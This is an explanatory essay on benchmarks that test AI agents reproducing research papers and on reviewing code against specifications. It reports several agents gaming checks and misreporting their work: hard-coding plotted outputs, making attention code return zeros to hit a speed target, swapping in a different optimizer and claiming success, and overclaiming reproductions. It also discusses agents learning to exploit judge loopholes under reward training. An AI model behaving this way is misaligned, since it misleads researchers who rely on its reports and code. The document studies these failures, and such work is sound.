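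An agent could describe the method perfectly, submit every file and get all the data right, yet score zero for code because it implemented something else. Its total would be $0.6 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.7$. An agent with the same marks for description and files, perfect code and completely wrong data would total $0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$. The formula therefore gives the unfaithful program a much higher score than the faithful one. The best agent that Qiu and colleagues tested, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 34 percent.

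PRBench's stricter measure counts an attempt as an end-to-end success only if all four grades are above 0.9, so a program with the wrong method fails however good its data is. None of the six agents tested in early 2026 succeeded on any task. Qiu and colleagues don't report how well the judge agrees with human experts, which matters most for the code grade.

One nuclear physics task shows how a simpler method can match some results and not others. In the paper's calculation, protons and neutrons move in a field they create together, and the program repeatedly updates the field until it is consistent with the particles. The agent used a fixed field instead. Its total binding energies and nuclear radii were still reasonably accurate, but its energies for individual particles were off by 6 to 14 megaelectronvolts, where the tolerance was 0.5. If the benchmark had checked only binding energies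 and radii, the wrong method could have passed.

In another task, the agent had to simulate a chain of interacting quantum particles. Part of its simulation repeated the warm-up stage without doing the main calculation, and its plotting scripts drew curves from formulas with fixed constants instead of using the simulation's results. The files had the right format, but some of the values were wrong by orders of magnitude. The task instructions had explicitly banned hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of such instructions during long runs.

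### RECLAIM

*RECLAIM* covers 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine learning conference. The benchmark's creators chose one target per paper: the cheapest experiment that still supports the paper's main claim, and the number it should produce. For 62 papers, the agent has to match that number within the paper's stated tolerance, or within 5 percent if the paper gives none. For most of the others, it has to beat a baseline or clear a threshold.

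The papers fall into three tiers, depending on what the authors released. The last column pools the results of the four agents that RECLAIM tested, each of which tried every paper once.

| Tier | Released by the authors | What the agent must do | Best agent | All four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained weights | Run the authors' code | 41% | 23% |
| Retrain | Code and data | Train the model | 27% | 22% |
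| Reimplement | No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% | 10% |

The agents were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. RECLAIM left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so these rates don't show what the strongest agents could do. The best rate for the Reimplement tier is just 5 out of 33 papers.

Limited computing time doesn't explain the low rates. Failed attempts used 29 percent of their allowance on average.

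#### How RECLAIM treats the wrong method

Claude Sonnet 5 audits each run. It treats the agent's report as unverified, traces every number back to the command that produced it, and can recompute results from saved outputs, but doesn't rerun the experiment. It scores the run from 0 to 10, and a score of 8 or more counts as a reproduction. It can also flag integrity violations, such as a number copied from the paper, a hard-coded constant, or an easier measurement presented as the target. If it rates a flag as high severity, the scoring program sets the score to zero, which happened to 53 runs.

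The audit rubric's methodological fidelity criterion covers whether the run used the right benchmark, protocol and experimental condition. The score definitions penalize departures from the method. A run that hits its target but has an unresolved departure from the protocol gets 7, which RECLAIM counts as partial, not reproduced. The criterion's text also includes the phrase "This never moves the score", but in context this appears to refer only to a note about random variation between runs, not to fidelity itself.

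This makes RECLAIM much stricter than a numerical comparison, but it depends heavily on what the auditor notices. The criterion covers the experiment as a whole and doesn't list the steps of each paper's algorithm, so an auditor could easily confirm the dataset, model and metric but miss that the optimizer applies weight decay in the wrong place.

The auditor did catch a wrong optimizer in one run. The paper proposed a way of training compressed neural networks and released no code. The target was 79.01 percent accuracy on a standard set of images in ten categories. When Muse Spark 1.2 implemented the update rule as written, accuracy was under 12 percent after two passes through the data, barely above guessing. The agent switched to a standard optimizer, reached 89.26 percent and reported success. The auditor recognized the standard optimizer as the kind of baseline the paper argues against,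 and the run scored zero. The accuracy was too high to be within 5 percent of the target, but a rule that accepted anything above the target would have passed the run.

In another run, the method was supposed to speed up a language model by replacing some of its attention layers, which relate words to each other, with a faster calculation. When its faithful version missed the target speed, MiniMax-M2.7 made the attention code return zeros, which is faster still. A speed test alone can't show that part of the model has stopped working, but the auditor disqualified the run.

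#### A target that the baseline also hits

A case that RECLAIM presents as a success is probably the best illustration of how weak a numerical match can be. The paper being replicated introduced LayerNorm Scaling, a change to the layers that standardize signals inside a language model. The target was a perplexity of 25.76, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the released code with an older copy in the paper's supplement and found that the released code didn't apply the method. The program converted the method's name to lower case and then compared it with a name in capitals, so the comparison always failed. Before starting any training runs, the agent fixed the error and checked that the model's outputs changed.

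| Model | Perplexity in the paper | Perplexity in the agent's run |
|---|---|---|
| With LayerNorm Scaling | 25.76 | 24.93 |
| Without it | 26.73 | 25.07 |

With a tolerance of 5 percent, any perplexity from 24.47 to 27.05 matches the target. All four numbers in the table are in that range, including both results without the method. An agent that ran the broken code without noticing the error could have matched the target with a model that didn't contain the method.

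The auditor gave this run 8 out of 10, and RECLAIM counts it as a reproduction. That is a fair verdict on the code, since the agent implemented the method and disclosed its fix. It is much less convincing evidence for the paper's claim, because the advantage of LayerNorm Scaling was 0.97 in the paper and only 0.14 in the agent's run, which used one random seed. The difference between the two models would have been a better target.

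#### Claimed and confirmed reproductions

Across 400 attempts, the agents claimed 128 reproductions and the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 overcounted its successes, claiming 43 when it had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, claiming 19 when it had 27. An agent's own report of success or failure is therefore poor evidence of whether it reproduced a paper.

Human graders also scored all 396 runs that started, without seeing the auditor's scores. Measured against their verdicts, the auditor's F1 for identifying reproductions was 0.82. If the humans had accepted 73 runs, as the auditor did, that F1 would mean they agreed on about 60 of them. The auditor is accurate enough to compare groups of runs, but I wouldn't use it to settle a dispute about a single paper. Only one person graded each run, so we can't tell how often two people would have disagreed.

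A language model also assigned each attempt one main outcome:

| Main outcome | Attempts out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment but missed the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the target | 72 |
| Reimplemented the method without checking it | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong model or dataset | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not get the software to work | 24 |
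| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Reported a number that came with the released code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The total for reproductions is one lower than the auditor's because one successful run got a different label.

Unchecked reimplementation was the most common error, occurring in 63 attempts. In each, the agent wrote some or all of the method itself and never compared any part of it with a number in the paper. In one case, MiniMax-M2.7's own version of a paper's baseline scored 54.21 percent, while the paper reported 61.4. The gap was a clear sign of a problem before the new method was added, but the agent kept building on the faulty baseline and finished at 40.82 percent, against a target of 65.9. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method usually checked the new component against a number in the paper before using much computing time on it.

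An agent can have trouble recognizing that it ran the wrong experiment, even when it has the evidence. Qwen3.6-27B had to test a route-planning method with one feature switched off. It ran the program with the feature set to on and then to off, and got the same result both times, 2.8574 percent. It correctly worked out that the program was reading the word "False" as true, so the feature had been on in both runs. In its next step, it still concluded that it was running the version without the feature. It later reported success, and the auditor gave it partial credit.

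RECLAIM classifies the 76 attempts that missed the tolerance as faithful, but nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers, so the misses could be due to mistakes by the agent, random variation, different hardware or errors in the papers.

### PaperBenchX

The 93 tasks in PaperBenchX use specialist software, such as simulators for antennas, optical devices and molecules. Each task specification lists the conditions to test, the quantities to measure and the evidence to provide. Wu and colleagues keep the reference solutions and most of the tasks private.

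PaperBenchX gives credit only for outputs produced in a clean replay. Once the agent has finished, the evaluator deletes all the results, rebuilds the software environment and restores only the files the agent submitted. It then runs the agent's script without internet access. This prevents an agent from passing off an old or downloaded results file as its own work.

Clean replay shows that the submitted program can produce the result, which is stronger evidence than a number in a report. It doesn't show that the program uses the right method, because a wrong calculation will usually give the same wrong answer every time, and a script that prints a stored number will also replay perfectly. PaperBenchX therefore requires other evidence from the replay, such as raw data, simulator logs and proof that the calculation settled on a stable answer.

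It also grades three stages separately. Modeling covers whether the agent set up the right system, execution covers whether the simulation ran properly, and validation covers whether the results support the paper's claim. In a task about a patterned optical material, for example, one modeling item checks that the simulated object has six layers with slots cut all the way through, and one validation item checks whether the light energy adds up. Such items resemble clauses in a specification and are much more informative than asking generally whether the method looks right.

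In a task on smartphone antennas, GPT-6-Astra defined a critical length as a parameter but never used it in the simulation model. The simulation ran and met several of the criteria for secondary measurements, but it did not reproduce the paper's central result. A reviewer who searched the code for the parameter would have found its definition and might have concluded that it was in use.

GPT-6-Astra, running in Codex, did best of the ten agents, averaging 59 percent and scoring above 90 percent, the threshold for a full reproduction, on 13 of the 93 tasks. On 71 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. Across all agents, scores averaged about 63 percent for modeling, 62 percent for execution and 43 percent for validation. Even when most of the setup looked right, the result was often wrong. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80 percent on both modeling and execution, only 53 were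 full reproductions.

A submission counts as a full reproduction if its weighted total meets a threshold, so it can pass while failing a requirement that is essential to the method but has a small weight. The judge is also a concern, because GPT-5.6-sol graded every submission, including its own. Wu and colleagues tested the grading system on deliberately corrupted submissions, but they don't report how often its grades match those of experts.

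### How much code the agent starts with

Agents have less room to depart from a paper's method when they start from the authors' code. *RECLAIM* compares several benchmarks that differ in this respect. In CORE-Bench, the agent reruns released code, and recent models have nearly solved it. AutoExperiment hides up to five functions in the working code of four papers, and the agent has to write them. If it leaves the rest of the code alone, a reviewer only needs to check those functions for departures. PaperBench agents write all the code, so departures could be anywhere in it.

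A high score on one type of task is weak evidence of a high score on another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 41 percent of the RECLAIM papers with released code and weights, but only 12 percent of those without code. The second figure is more relevant to someone choosing an agent to implement a new method.

Released code isn't always a reliable guide to a paper's method, as the LayerNorm Scaling case shows. In another RECLAIM run, the paper set a parameter to 0.9, but the released training script never passed this value on, so the program silently used 0.5. Muse Spark 1.2 found and corrected the error, but an agent that ran the code unchanged would not have implemented the method the paper describes.

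The organizers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge reported on 2,200 papers in August 2026. According to RECLAIM, they told their LLM judge not to trust agents' assessments of their own work, and they rechecked every claim that a paper's result was false. Rechecking is important because an agent that implements the wrong method can easily appear to disprove a correct paper. Claims of success deserve the same suspicion, although people are unlikely to dispute them.

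### When the judge becomes a training reward

A benchmark's score can depend heavily on the choice of judge. *RECLAIM* cites a study of papers written by an AI system, in which the share judged comparable to the human originals ranged from 14 to 82 percent depending on the judge model. The study compared manuscripts, not code, but its result is a good reason to ask for a judge's error rate before relying on its scores.

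A judge's measured error rate can become out of date if developers use the judge's score as a training reward, since the agent may learn shortcuts that the judge misses. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of faithful implementations and 20 percent of those that depart from the intended method. A pass then multiplies the odds that the code is faithful by 4.5. If training teaches the agent to write unfaithful code that passes 60 percent of the time, a pass from the same judge multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

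Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out loopholes in their rubrics and that agents may have an incentive to exploit them. An agent trained on a judge's scores can learn what the judge tends to accept without seeing the rubric, so hiding the rubric during a test doesn't solve this. After such training, developers would need to measure the judge's accuracy again on the new agent's code, using experts or a checking method that played no part in the reward.

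## Reviewing the code line by line against a written specification

In a *line-referenced review*, a team writes down what the method requires, finds the lines of code that implement each requirement, and records whether they do so correctly. A team with a single reproduction to check can use this approach and doesn't need a scoring rubric like PaperBench's.

Reviewing code against a specification can find mismatches in programs that pass a numerical check. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 96 repositories that AI agents had written along with reports of their results. Thirty-three reproduced their reported numbers, but eight of these had at least one mismatch between the code and the report. An automated review that read the code without running it caught seven of the eight.

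### Writing the specification

The specification should come first, because a reviewer who starts from the code can easily assume that whatever it does is what the method requires. Code doesn't show what its author intended, so Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes that authors submit a short manifest with their code. For each claim, the manifest names the script that produces the evidence, the metric, the baselines and the expected direction of the result. This is only a proposal, meant for peer review. A specification for a reimplementation needs more detail, because it has to cover how the method works as well as what it should achieve.

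A practical way to write the specification is to split the method into numbered clauses under five headings: equations, order of steps, data, training and evaluation. Each clause should contain one requirement. "Train with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001 for 90 epochs" contains three, and a reviewer who treats it as one could confirm the learning rate without checking the optimizer or the number of epochs. Order needs its own clauses because two steps that are each correct can still produce an error if they run in the wrong order. For example, computing the average of a dataset before splitting off the test set lets information from the test set into training.

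Each clause then gets one of three labels:

- **Fixed:** the code must do exactly this.
- **Free:** the method leaves the choice open, as with the number of processes that load the data.
- **Unstated:** the choice may well matter but the paper doesn't settle it, as with whether weight decay applies to bias terms. The agent has to choose something, and the specification should record what it chose and why.

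Choices that the specification leaves open can still affect the result. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote cards that fixed the required behaviour of a mechanism and left other choices open, then had agents write twelve new programs for each card. Among programs that a language model judged faithful, accuracy had a standard deviation of around one percentage point. In one typical case, the twelve programs scored between 86.25 and 87.50 percent, a difference of two items on a test of 160. If a paper's claimed improvement is about that size, the specification should leave very little open.

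Some sentences in a paper have more than one reasonable reading. "The largest value is 0.37", for instance, could refer to an exact or a rounded value. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends listing every reading before running any check, and never picking the one that is easiest to verify. If a claim could be true on one reading and false on another, the paper treats each reading as a separate claim and checks both, and the person responsible for the research decides which one was meant. An agent shouldn't make this decision after writing the code, because it may favor the reading that its code already satisfies.

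The specification should end with a list of permitted adaptations, like the approved workarounds in ABE-Ralph's contracts, and state a condition for each. For example, an agent might be allowed to split batches to save memory, but only if the loss is a simple average over examples. A setting's name is a poor guide to whether changing it is safe. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) points out that batch size looks like an engineering detail but can change how the optimizer behaves and how the network normalizes its signals.

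### When the paper and the authors' code disagree

Released code often differs from the paper it accompanies. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real examples. In one, the paper describes adjusting a network's internal signals $f$ with a scale $\sigma$ and a shift $\mu$, as $\sigma \circ f + \mu$. The code first passes $\sigma$ and $\mu$ through a sigmoid function, which keeps both between 0 and 1. The scale can then only shrink the signals and the shift can never be negative, so the model is more limited than the one in the paper. Such differences often have innocent causes. Different people may have written the code and the paper, or the authors may have simplified the text or updated the code later.

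Whether to follow the written description or the code depends on the purpose of the reproduction. A test of the paper's claim should usually follow the written description, because that is the method other people will think they are using. If the aim is to explain the published number, the code that produced it is better evidence of the method used, as with the extras in PPO's standard code. However, the released code may not be the version that produced the number, as RECLAIM's LayerNorm Scaling case suggests.

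The best solution is to ask the authors. If they don't reply, the team can write the clause both ways, implement both versions and report both results. If the team has time for only one, the specification should name the chosen source and give the reason before any results come in. Otherwise, the team could too easily choose whichever version hits the target.

### Study contracts

Waks and Glocker propose a specification for a whole study, which they call a *study contract*. A human approves it before the agent starts work, and the agent can't change it afterwards without invalidating the approval. It has eight parts:

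$$C = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, \Pi)$$

$Q$ is the question and the scope of the claim, $D$ the data, $A$ the methods under comparison, and $M$ the metrics and decision rules. $R$ lists the runs that should take place, $O$ the evidence each claim needs, $H$ the approvals, and $\Pi$ the permitted adaptations.

The contract is a response to six "channels" through which an agent could drift from the approved study, even without intending to deceive. Waks and Glocker haven't tested how often agents drift in these ways.

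| Channel | How the study drifts |
|---|---|
| Design underspecification | The plan leaves the data split or the comparison open, and the agent settles it after seeing the data |
| Binding drift | A human approves one plan, but a later edit to the configuration runs another |
| Semantic drift | A change to the science passes as routine engineering |
| Survivorship drift | Failed or cancelled runs disappear from the count |
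| Scope inflation | A benchmark result becomes a claim about patients or the general population |
| Reconstruction drift | Nobody can rebuild the study without the agent's private chat or memory |

Survivorship drift shows why the contract has to list the runs in advance. If it lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the agent must account for all 24. A reviewer who sees only the 20 successful results may find nothing wrong with them.

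#### Identical packages, different requirements

Suppose teams A and B submit identical code, results and reports, without a check on a second dataset. Team A's contract required that check for the report's claim, while team B's made it optional. Team B's study is therefore valid under its contract, and team A's is not.

A reviewer who sees only the package $p$ and applies a decision rule $d$ gives both teams the same verdict, $d(p)$, because their packages are identical. Any definite verdict must therefore be wrong for one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the probability of each verdict is also the same for both teams. A more capable reviewer has the same problem. The only good options are to abstain or to ask for the contract.

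A reviewer who understands every line of a program still needs the specification to judge whether the program is correct. For example, a program that uses Adam with an L2 penalty is correct if that is the specified method, but wrong if the specified method is AdamW.

#### The eight-pair test

To illustrate this limit, Waks and Glocker wrote eight pairs of study packages, each with a clean version and a version with one planted fault. A rule-based checker given the approved contract caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then judged every package without the contract.

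Eighteen judges each reviewed eight faulty packages, for 144 reviews in total. They flagged a fault in 104, abstained in 32 and failed to give a usable answer in the other eight. No judge called a faulty package clean.

| Planted fault | Judges that flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Compiled settings don't match the approved ones | 18 |
| Compared methods get unequal budgets | 17 |
| Broad claim rests only on internal evidence | 17 |
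| Files for rebuilding the study are incomplete | 17 |
| Executed workload differs from the approved one | 16 |
| A file doesn't match its recorded fingerprint | 16 |
| No declared data split | 2 |
| Required metric file is missing | 1 |

The judges nearly always noticed when two parts of a package contradicted each other. They almost never flagged the two faults in which something was missing, as the argument about identical packages would predict.

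However, the test is weak evidence that rule-based checking is better than a language model. Waks and Glocker stress that the checker had the contract and a rule written for the particular fault, while the judges had neither. The judges were also told to look for the two absence faults, undeclared splits and missing metric files, but to remember that absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect and to abstain if unsure. Some of their low scores may therefore come from following these instructions. A fair comparison would give both sides the contract, and Waks and Glocker haven't yet run one.

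### Reading in both directions

Once the specification is settled, the reviewer looks for the lines that implement each clause. It's best to start from the script that produces the reported number and follow its calls through functions and configuration files to the calculation. A reviewer who only searches for a term such as "AdamW" may find a function that the script never uses.

The reviewer then writes down in plain words what the lines do, before comparing them with the clause. Eigner and colleagues recommend a literal description, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only". This makes it harder to read the intended method into code that does something narrower. They also keep the builders' reasoning from the auditor, who sees only the agreed target, the source and the finished work. Otherwise, a reviewer who would have spotted an error independently could miss it after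 reading an agent's confident explanation of its code.

Reviewers give each clause a verdict: implemented, partly implemented, contradicted, not found or undecided. They must be free to answer "undecided", or they will tend to guess in the program's favour.

Next, the reviewer traces every consequential line of code back to a clause in the specification. A line is consequential if changing it could change the reported result. This finds steps that nobody specified, such as a filter that drops difficult examples. If a line has no matching clause and isn't a permitted adaptation, either the code departs from the intended method or the specification is incomplete.

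Here is part of such a review for an invented program that was supposed to use AdamW:

| Clause | Status | Lines | What the code does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1. Apply weight decay directly to the weights | Fixed | `train.py` 41 | Creates `Adam` with `weight_decay=0.01`, which adds the decay to the gradient | Contradicted |
| T2. Start at a learning rate of 0.001 and follow a cosine schedule | Fixed | `train.py` 41–44, 67 | Sets the rate and updates the schedule after each epoch | Implemented |
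| T3. Whether to decay bias terms | Unstated | `train.py` 41 | Decays every parameter | Record the choice |
| No clause | None | `train.py` 63 | Limits the size of each gradient | Unexplained |

The error in T1 is easy to miss because the code contains the words "weight decay" and the right number. To catch it, the reviewer has to know that in PyTorch, the library this program uses, the setting means different things for `Adam` and `AdamW`. The reviewer can find the last row only by reading from the code back to the specification.

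Software engineers have long used similar methods to review code. At IBM in the 1970s, Michael Fagan developed a formal inspection in which one member of a small team paraphrases the code aloud while the others look for errors. A moderator later checks that the author has fixed the errors. In aviation, the standard DO-178C requires developers of the more critical aircraft software to trace requirements to source code and source code back to requirements. The backward trace exposes code that no requirement calls for. Reviewers of research code have the same reason to read in both directions, though they don't need an aircraft manufacturer's paperwork.

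### How well language models find mismatches

Agents can write code much faster than people can carefully review it. Baumgärtner and Gurevych built the SciCoQA dataset to test whether language models can do the reviewing. Of its 635 discrepancies between papers and code, 92 are real and come from complaints on GitHub and reports by people who tried to reproduce a paper. GPT-5 created the other 543 by altering the code of real projects, including some in physics and biology.

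SciCoQA counts only meaningful conflicts between the described method and the code as discrepancies. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude both ordinary bugs and default settings that a user can change to match the paper, so SciCoQA covers only part of what counts as mechanism drift.

Each of 22 models received a paper and its code and had to list the discrepancies between them. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7 percent). GPT-5 found 70 percent of the synthetic ones, but it may have had an advantage because it created them.

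The models also reported many discrepancies that weren't in the dataset. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked 224 of these by hand, from 20 papers in their own fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 94.1 percent of the time, GPT-5 85.7 percent and the smaller GPT-OSS 20B 67.0 percent. The researchers then pooled the genuine discrepancies for these papers, leaving out minor ones, to get a fuller list of 129.

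| Model | Share of its reports that were correct | Share of the 129 discrepancies it found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

When one of the stronger models flags a mismatch, it's usually worth investigating, but a report of no mismatches is weak evidence that the code follows the specification. Missed errors are worse than false alarms in a safety check, because a person can dismiss a false alarm after reading the flagged lines, but nobody goes back to look for an error the model missed.

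The models did best on steps that were in the paper but missing from the code, where the paper works as a checklist. They did worst on important steps in the code that the paper left out. To find these, a model has to pick out the few lines that affect the science from a large amount of code that papers don't normally describe, such as file handling. A good specification helps by stating which choices are left to the programmer.

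Recall also fell steadily as inputs got longer. A typical paper and its code came to about 57,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and 73 of the 276 papers, with their code, exceeded 100,000. The drop in recall is a good reason to give a model one clause at a time with only the relevant files, instead of asking it to check the whole repository at once.

Some of the models' success may come from having seen the papers in training. Most did worst on the newest papers, which were largely absent from their training data. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych supplied only the code, the leading models still found about half as many real discrepancies as they did with both the paper and the code, perhaps by using comments in the code or recalling the paper. The models could therefore do worse on a new, unpublished method.

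#### Newer models and two-way review

Later results are much better. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which some agents extract claims from the paper and look for them in the code, while others pick out notable steps in the code and look for them in the paper. The system records code locations and a verdict for each claim. Liu and colleagues tested it on SciCoQA's 92 real discrepancies, using GPT-5.4 throughout.

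| Method | Discrepancies found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% |
| One agent, told to read in both directions | 64.1% | 84.3% |
| Several agents reading in both directions | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% |

Reading in both directions finds more errors but also produces more false alarms, which Liu and colleagues trace to two causes. First, an agent may fill in details that the paper never specified and then report that the code lacks them. To prevent this, Dude has a paper agent and a code agent go back and forth until the claim contains only what the paper supports. Second, an agent may report trivial code as an undisclosed part of the method, so Dude filters code by its relevance to the paper's contribution. For example, code that stores numbers at lower precision is essential in a paper about compressing models but trivial in one about a new network design.

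Dude improved most over a single agent on details missing from the paper, where it found 28.5 percentage points more, averaged over four models. With GPT-5.4, it used only 7 percent more tokens.

A single GPT-5.4 agent also beat the earlier record of 46.7 percent, but the model itself may not account for all of the improvement, because the two studies used different judges and GPT-5.4 could search the code with tools. Memory is a concern here too, but Dude also did well on 20 recent conference papers, reporting 45 valid discrepancies and three invalid ones, compared with 29 and three for a single agent. Liu and colleagues couldn't afford to test the newest models available to them, so 80 percent is probably not the limit. Still, Dude missed about one in five of the known discrepancies.

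False alarms were much more common in Shen and colleagues' study, where agents had written all the code, making it closer to the task of checking an agent's work. Of the 96 repositories, 28 had a real mismatch. The reported accuracy and recall imply that the study's own system, ReAgent, found 23 of these and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 clean repositories. They also imply that Codex found 19 and wrongly flagged 47, and that an older auditing method found all 28 but flagged 94 of the 96 repositories. All three used GPT-5.4. Because false alarms can be this common, a reviewer should insist on file and line references so that a person can check each reported mismatch quickly.

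How an agent system is organized can affect how often its papers match its code. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers written by five such systems. The worst system described its code correctly in only 3 of 15 papers. That system wrote the code and the paper in separate stages, and its writing agent never saw how the program worked. Meng and colleagues' own system checks each claim against its evidence before finishing a paper, and 14 of its 15 papers matched the code.

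That result is encouraging, but the test was lenient. A paper failed only if it described a fundamentally different algorithm, so a program with the wrong form of weight decay would probably have passed. An agent writing its own paper can also fix a mismatch by changing the text instead of the code, which it can't do when reproducing someone else's method.

### Does an AI reviewer share the author's blind spots?

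If the same language model writes and reviews a program, it may miss an error for the same reason it made it. Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review is circular without an external specification, because the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Three small experiments explore this, each using five short functions with one planted bug per function.

The first test used five classic programming errors, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule. Claude reviewed code that Claude had written and caught all five in every run, which is evidence that it does not generally overlook bugs in its own code.

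In the second experiment, the functions broke conventions from specialist fields. Claude caught three of the five bugs in every run and a fourth in four out of five runs. It never caught the fifth, in which the code interpolated interest rates linearly. That looks reasonable unless one knows that bond markets interpolate on a logarithmic scale.

The third experiment used new specialist bugs and four AI reviewers, each of which reviewed every function five times.

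| Function with the planted bug | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the fuel function, someone had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed the error in all five runs, and its output each time gave the swapped values as the official rule. Gemini caught the error every time, so using a different company's model can help. But no model caught the error in the medical codes.

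Tests written from a specification caught every bug in all three experiments. Comparing them with the AI reviewers is unfair, as Zietsman acknowledges, because whoever wrote the tests knew where the bugs were. The experiments also never formally tested an AI reviewer that had the specification, as it would in a line-referenced review. Zietsman came close by accident in the second experiment, where the original comments stated the correct conventions. Claude could compare the code with them, so Zietsman had to replace the comments and start again. The experiments therefore support giving the reviewer a specification more than they support avoiding AI reviewers.

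Experts who have assessed AI reviewers also see value in them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could open any code submitted with the papers, and in 28 comments the scientists praised them for doing so and using what they found. One AI reviewer noticed that a physics paper's equations and code left it unclear which form of a calculation had been used. The scientist assessing that review was impressed, and admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes so long.

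An AI reviewer that reads the code may therefore be more useful than a human who doesn't have time to. But people wrote the papers in this study, so it can't show whether an AI reviewer would miss an AI author's mistakes. A second AI reviewer may also add less than a second person would, since two criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about 21 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers.

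AI reviewers also sometimes lost track of material spread over many files. In 37 comments, the scientists complained that a reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. A person should therefore search again before accepting that something is missing.

### What reading misses

Even a careful reader can be wrong about which code runs, as with the unused search in Fei and colleagues' quantum task. Shen and colleagues' list of problems to check for includes modules that the program bypasses or never calls. They found only one case in 96 repositories, so the fault may be rare, but it makes an unimplemented clause look implemented. Chen proposes recording which parts of the code execute while the program produces its reported results. The reviewer could then compare that record with the lines cited for each clause.

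A program's settings can also differ from those in its configuration file, because a command-line argument or environment variable may override them. Meng and colleagues found a program that tuned its parameters only if a particular environment variable was set. It scored 26.26 with tuning and 22.34 without. A reviewer who reads only the repository can't tell whether tuning was on when the reported score was produced. The simplest remedy is for the program to save its final settings at the start of every run.

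Library code is harder still to check, because the important line may not be in the repository. If a program calls PyTorch's `AdamW` without giving a decay strength, the library defaults to 0.01. Even a value copied correctly from the paper can be wrong. In Loshchilov and Hutter's update rule, each step shrinks the weights by $\eta_t\lambda\theta$, but PyTorch also multiplies this by the learning rate $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the same $\lambda$ gives a decay 1,000 times weaker in PyTorch. Most reviewers would pass the line, because the optimizer's name and the decay value both match the specification.

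Language models can also report mismatches that don't exist. Some of GPT-5's false alarms on SciCoQA came from wrong assumptions about what a library function does. For any clause of the specification that depends on a library, the reviewer should read the documentation for the installed version or run the function on a small input with a known answer.

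## Testing whether the code behaves as the method should

Testers can run whole components of a method, as well as library functions, on small inputs with known answers. This can reveal much more than the headline number, because they can pick inputs for which the specified method and a likely mistake give different results.

Two programs have *behavioural equivalence* if they give the same outputs, within a tolerance $\tau$, on every input that matters. If $X$ is the set of those inputs, programs $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent when

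$$|P(x) - Q(x)| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Suppose $P$ always returns 0, while $Q$ takes a number $n$, runs another program $R$ for $n$ steps, and returns 1 if $R$ has finished and 0 if it hasn't. With a tolerance below 1, $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent only if $R$ never finishes. A general test for equivalence would therefore reveal whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. For this reason, according to *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003), any tool that looks for differences between programs must be unsound or incomplete.

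Testing gives evidence only about the kinds of input that somebody tried. If two programs agree on $n$ randomly drawn inputs, then with 95 percent confidence they disagree on at most about $3/n$ of inputs drawn the same way, which is 0.3 percent after a thousand agreements.

### Differential testing

A *reference implementation* is a program that the tester trusts to implement the method. In *differential testing*, the tester runs the new program and the reference on the same inputs and investigates any difference in their outputs. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes using this approach on C compilers. The tester doesn't have to work out the right answer to each case by hand, so a computer can run millions of cases.

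It's best to compare training programs stage by stage. The tester loads the same starting weights and the same batch into both programs, either switches off randomness or supplies the same random draws, and then compares the preprocessed data, each layer's output, the loss, the gradients and the updated weights, in that order. The earliest mismatch shows where to look, which a comparison of final accuracies can't do. The RECLAIM agents that rebuilt methods successfully usually did a rougher version of this by checking each new part against a number in the paper.

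McKeeman's experience with compilers is useful here in three ways:

- **Inputs have to reach the important code.** Random characters rarely got past a compiler's opening stage, so McKeeman generated valid C programs instead. Similarly, a language model tested only on sentences of equal length may never run the code that handles padding.
- **Some differences are legitimate.** The C standard leaves certain choices to the compiler, just as a specification leaves some clauses free. The tester has to exclude these or deal with a stream of false alarms.
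- **Settings are inputs too.** McKeeman's list includes command-line flags, configuration files and environment variables. The very first test with generated flags found a compiler that couldn't compile its own header files.

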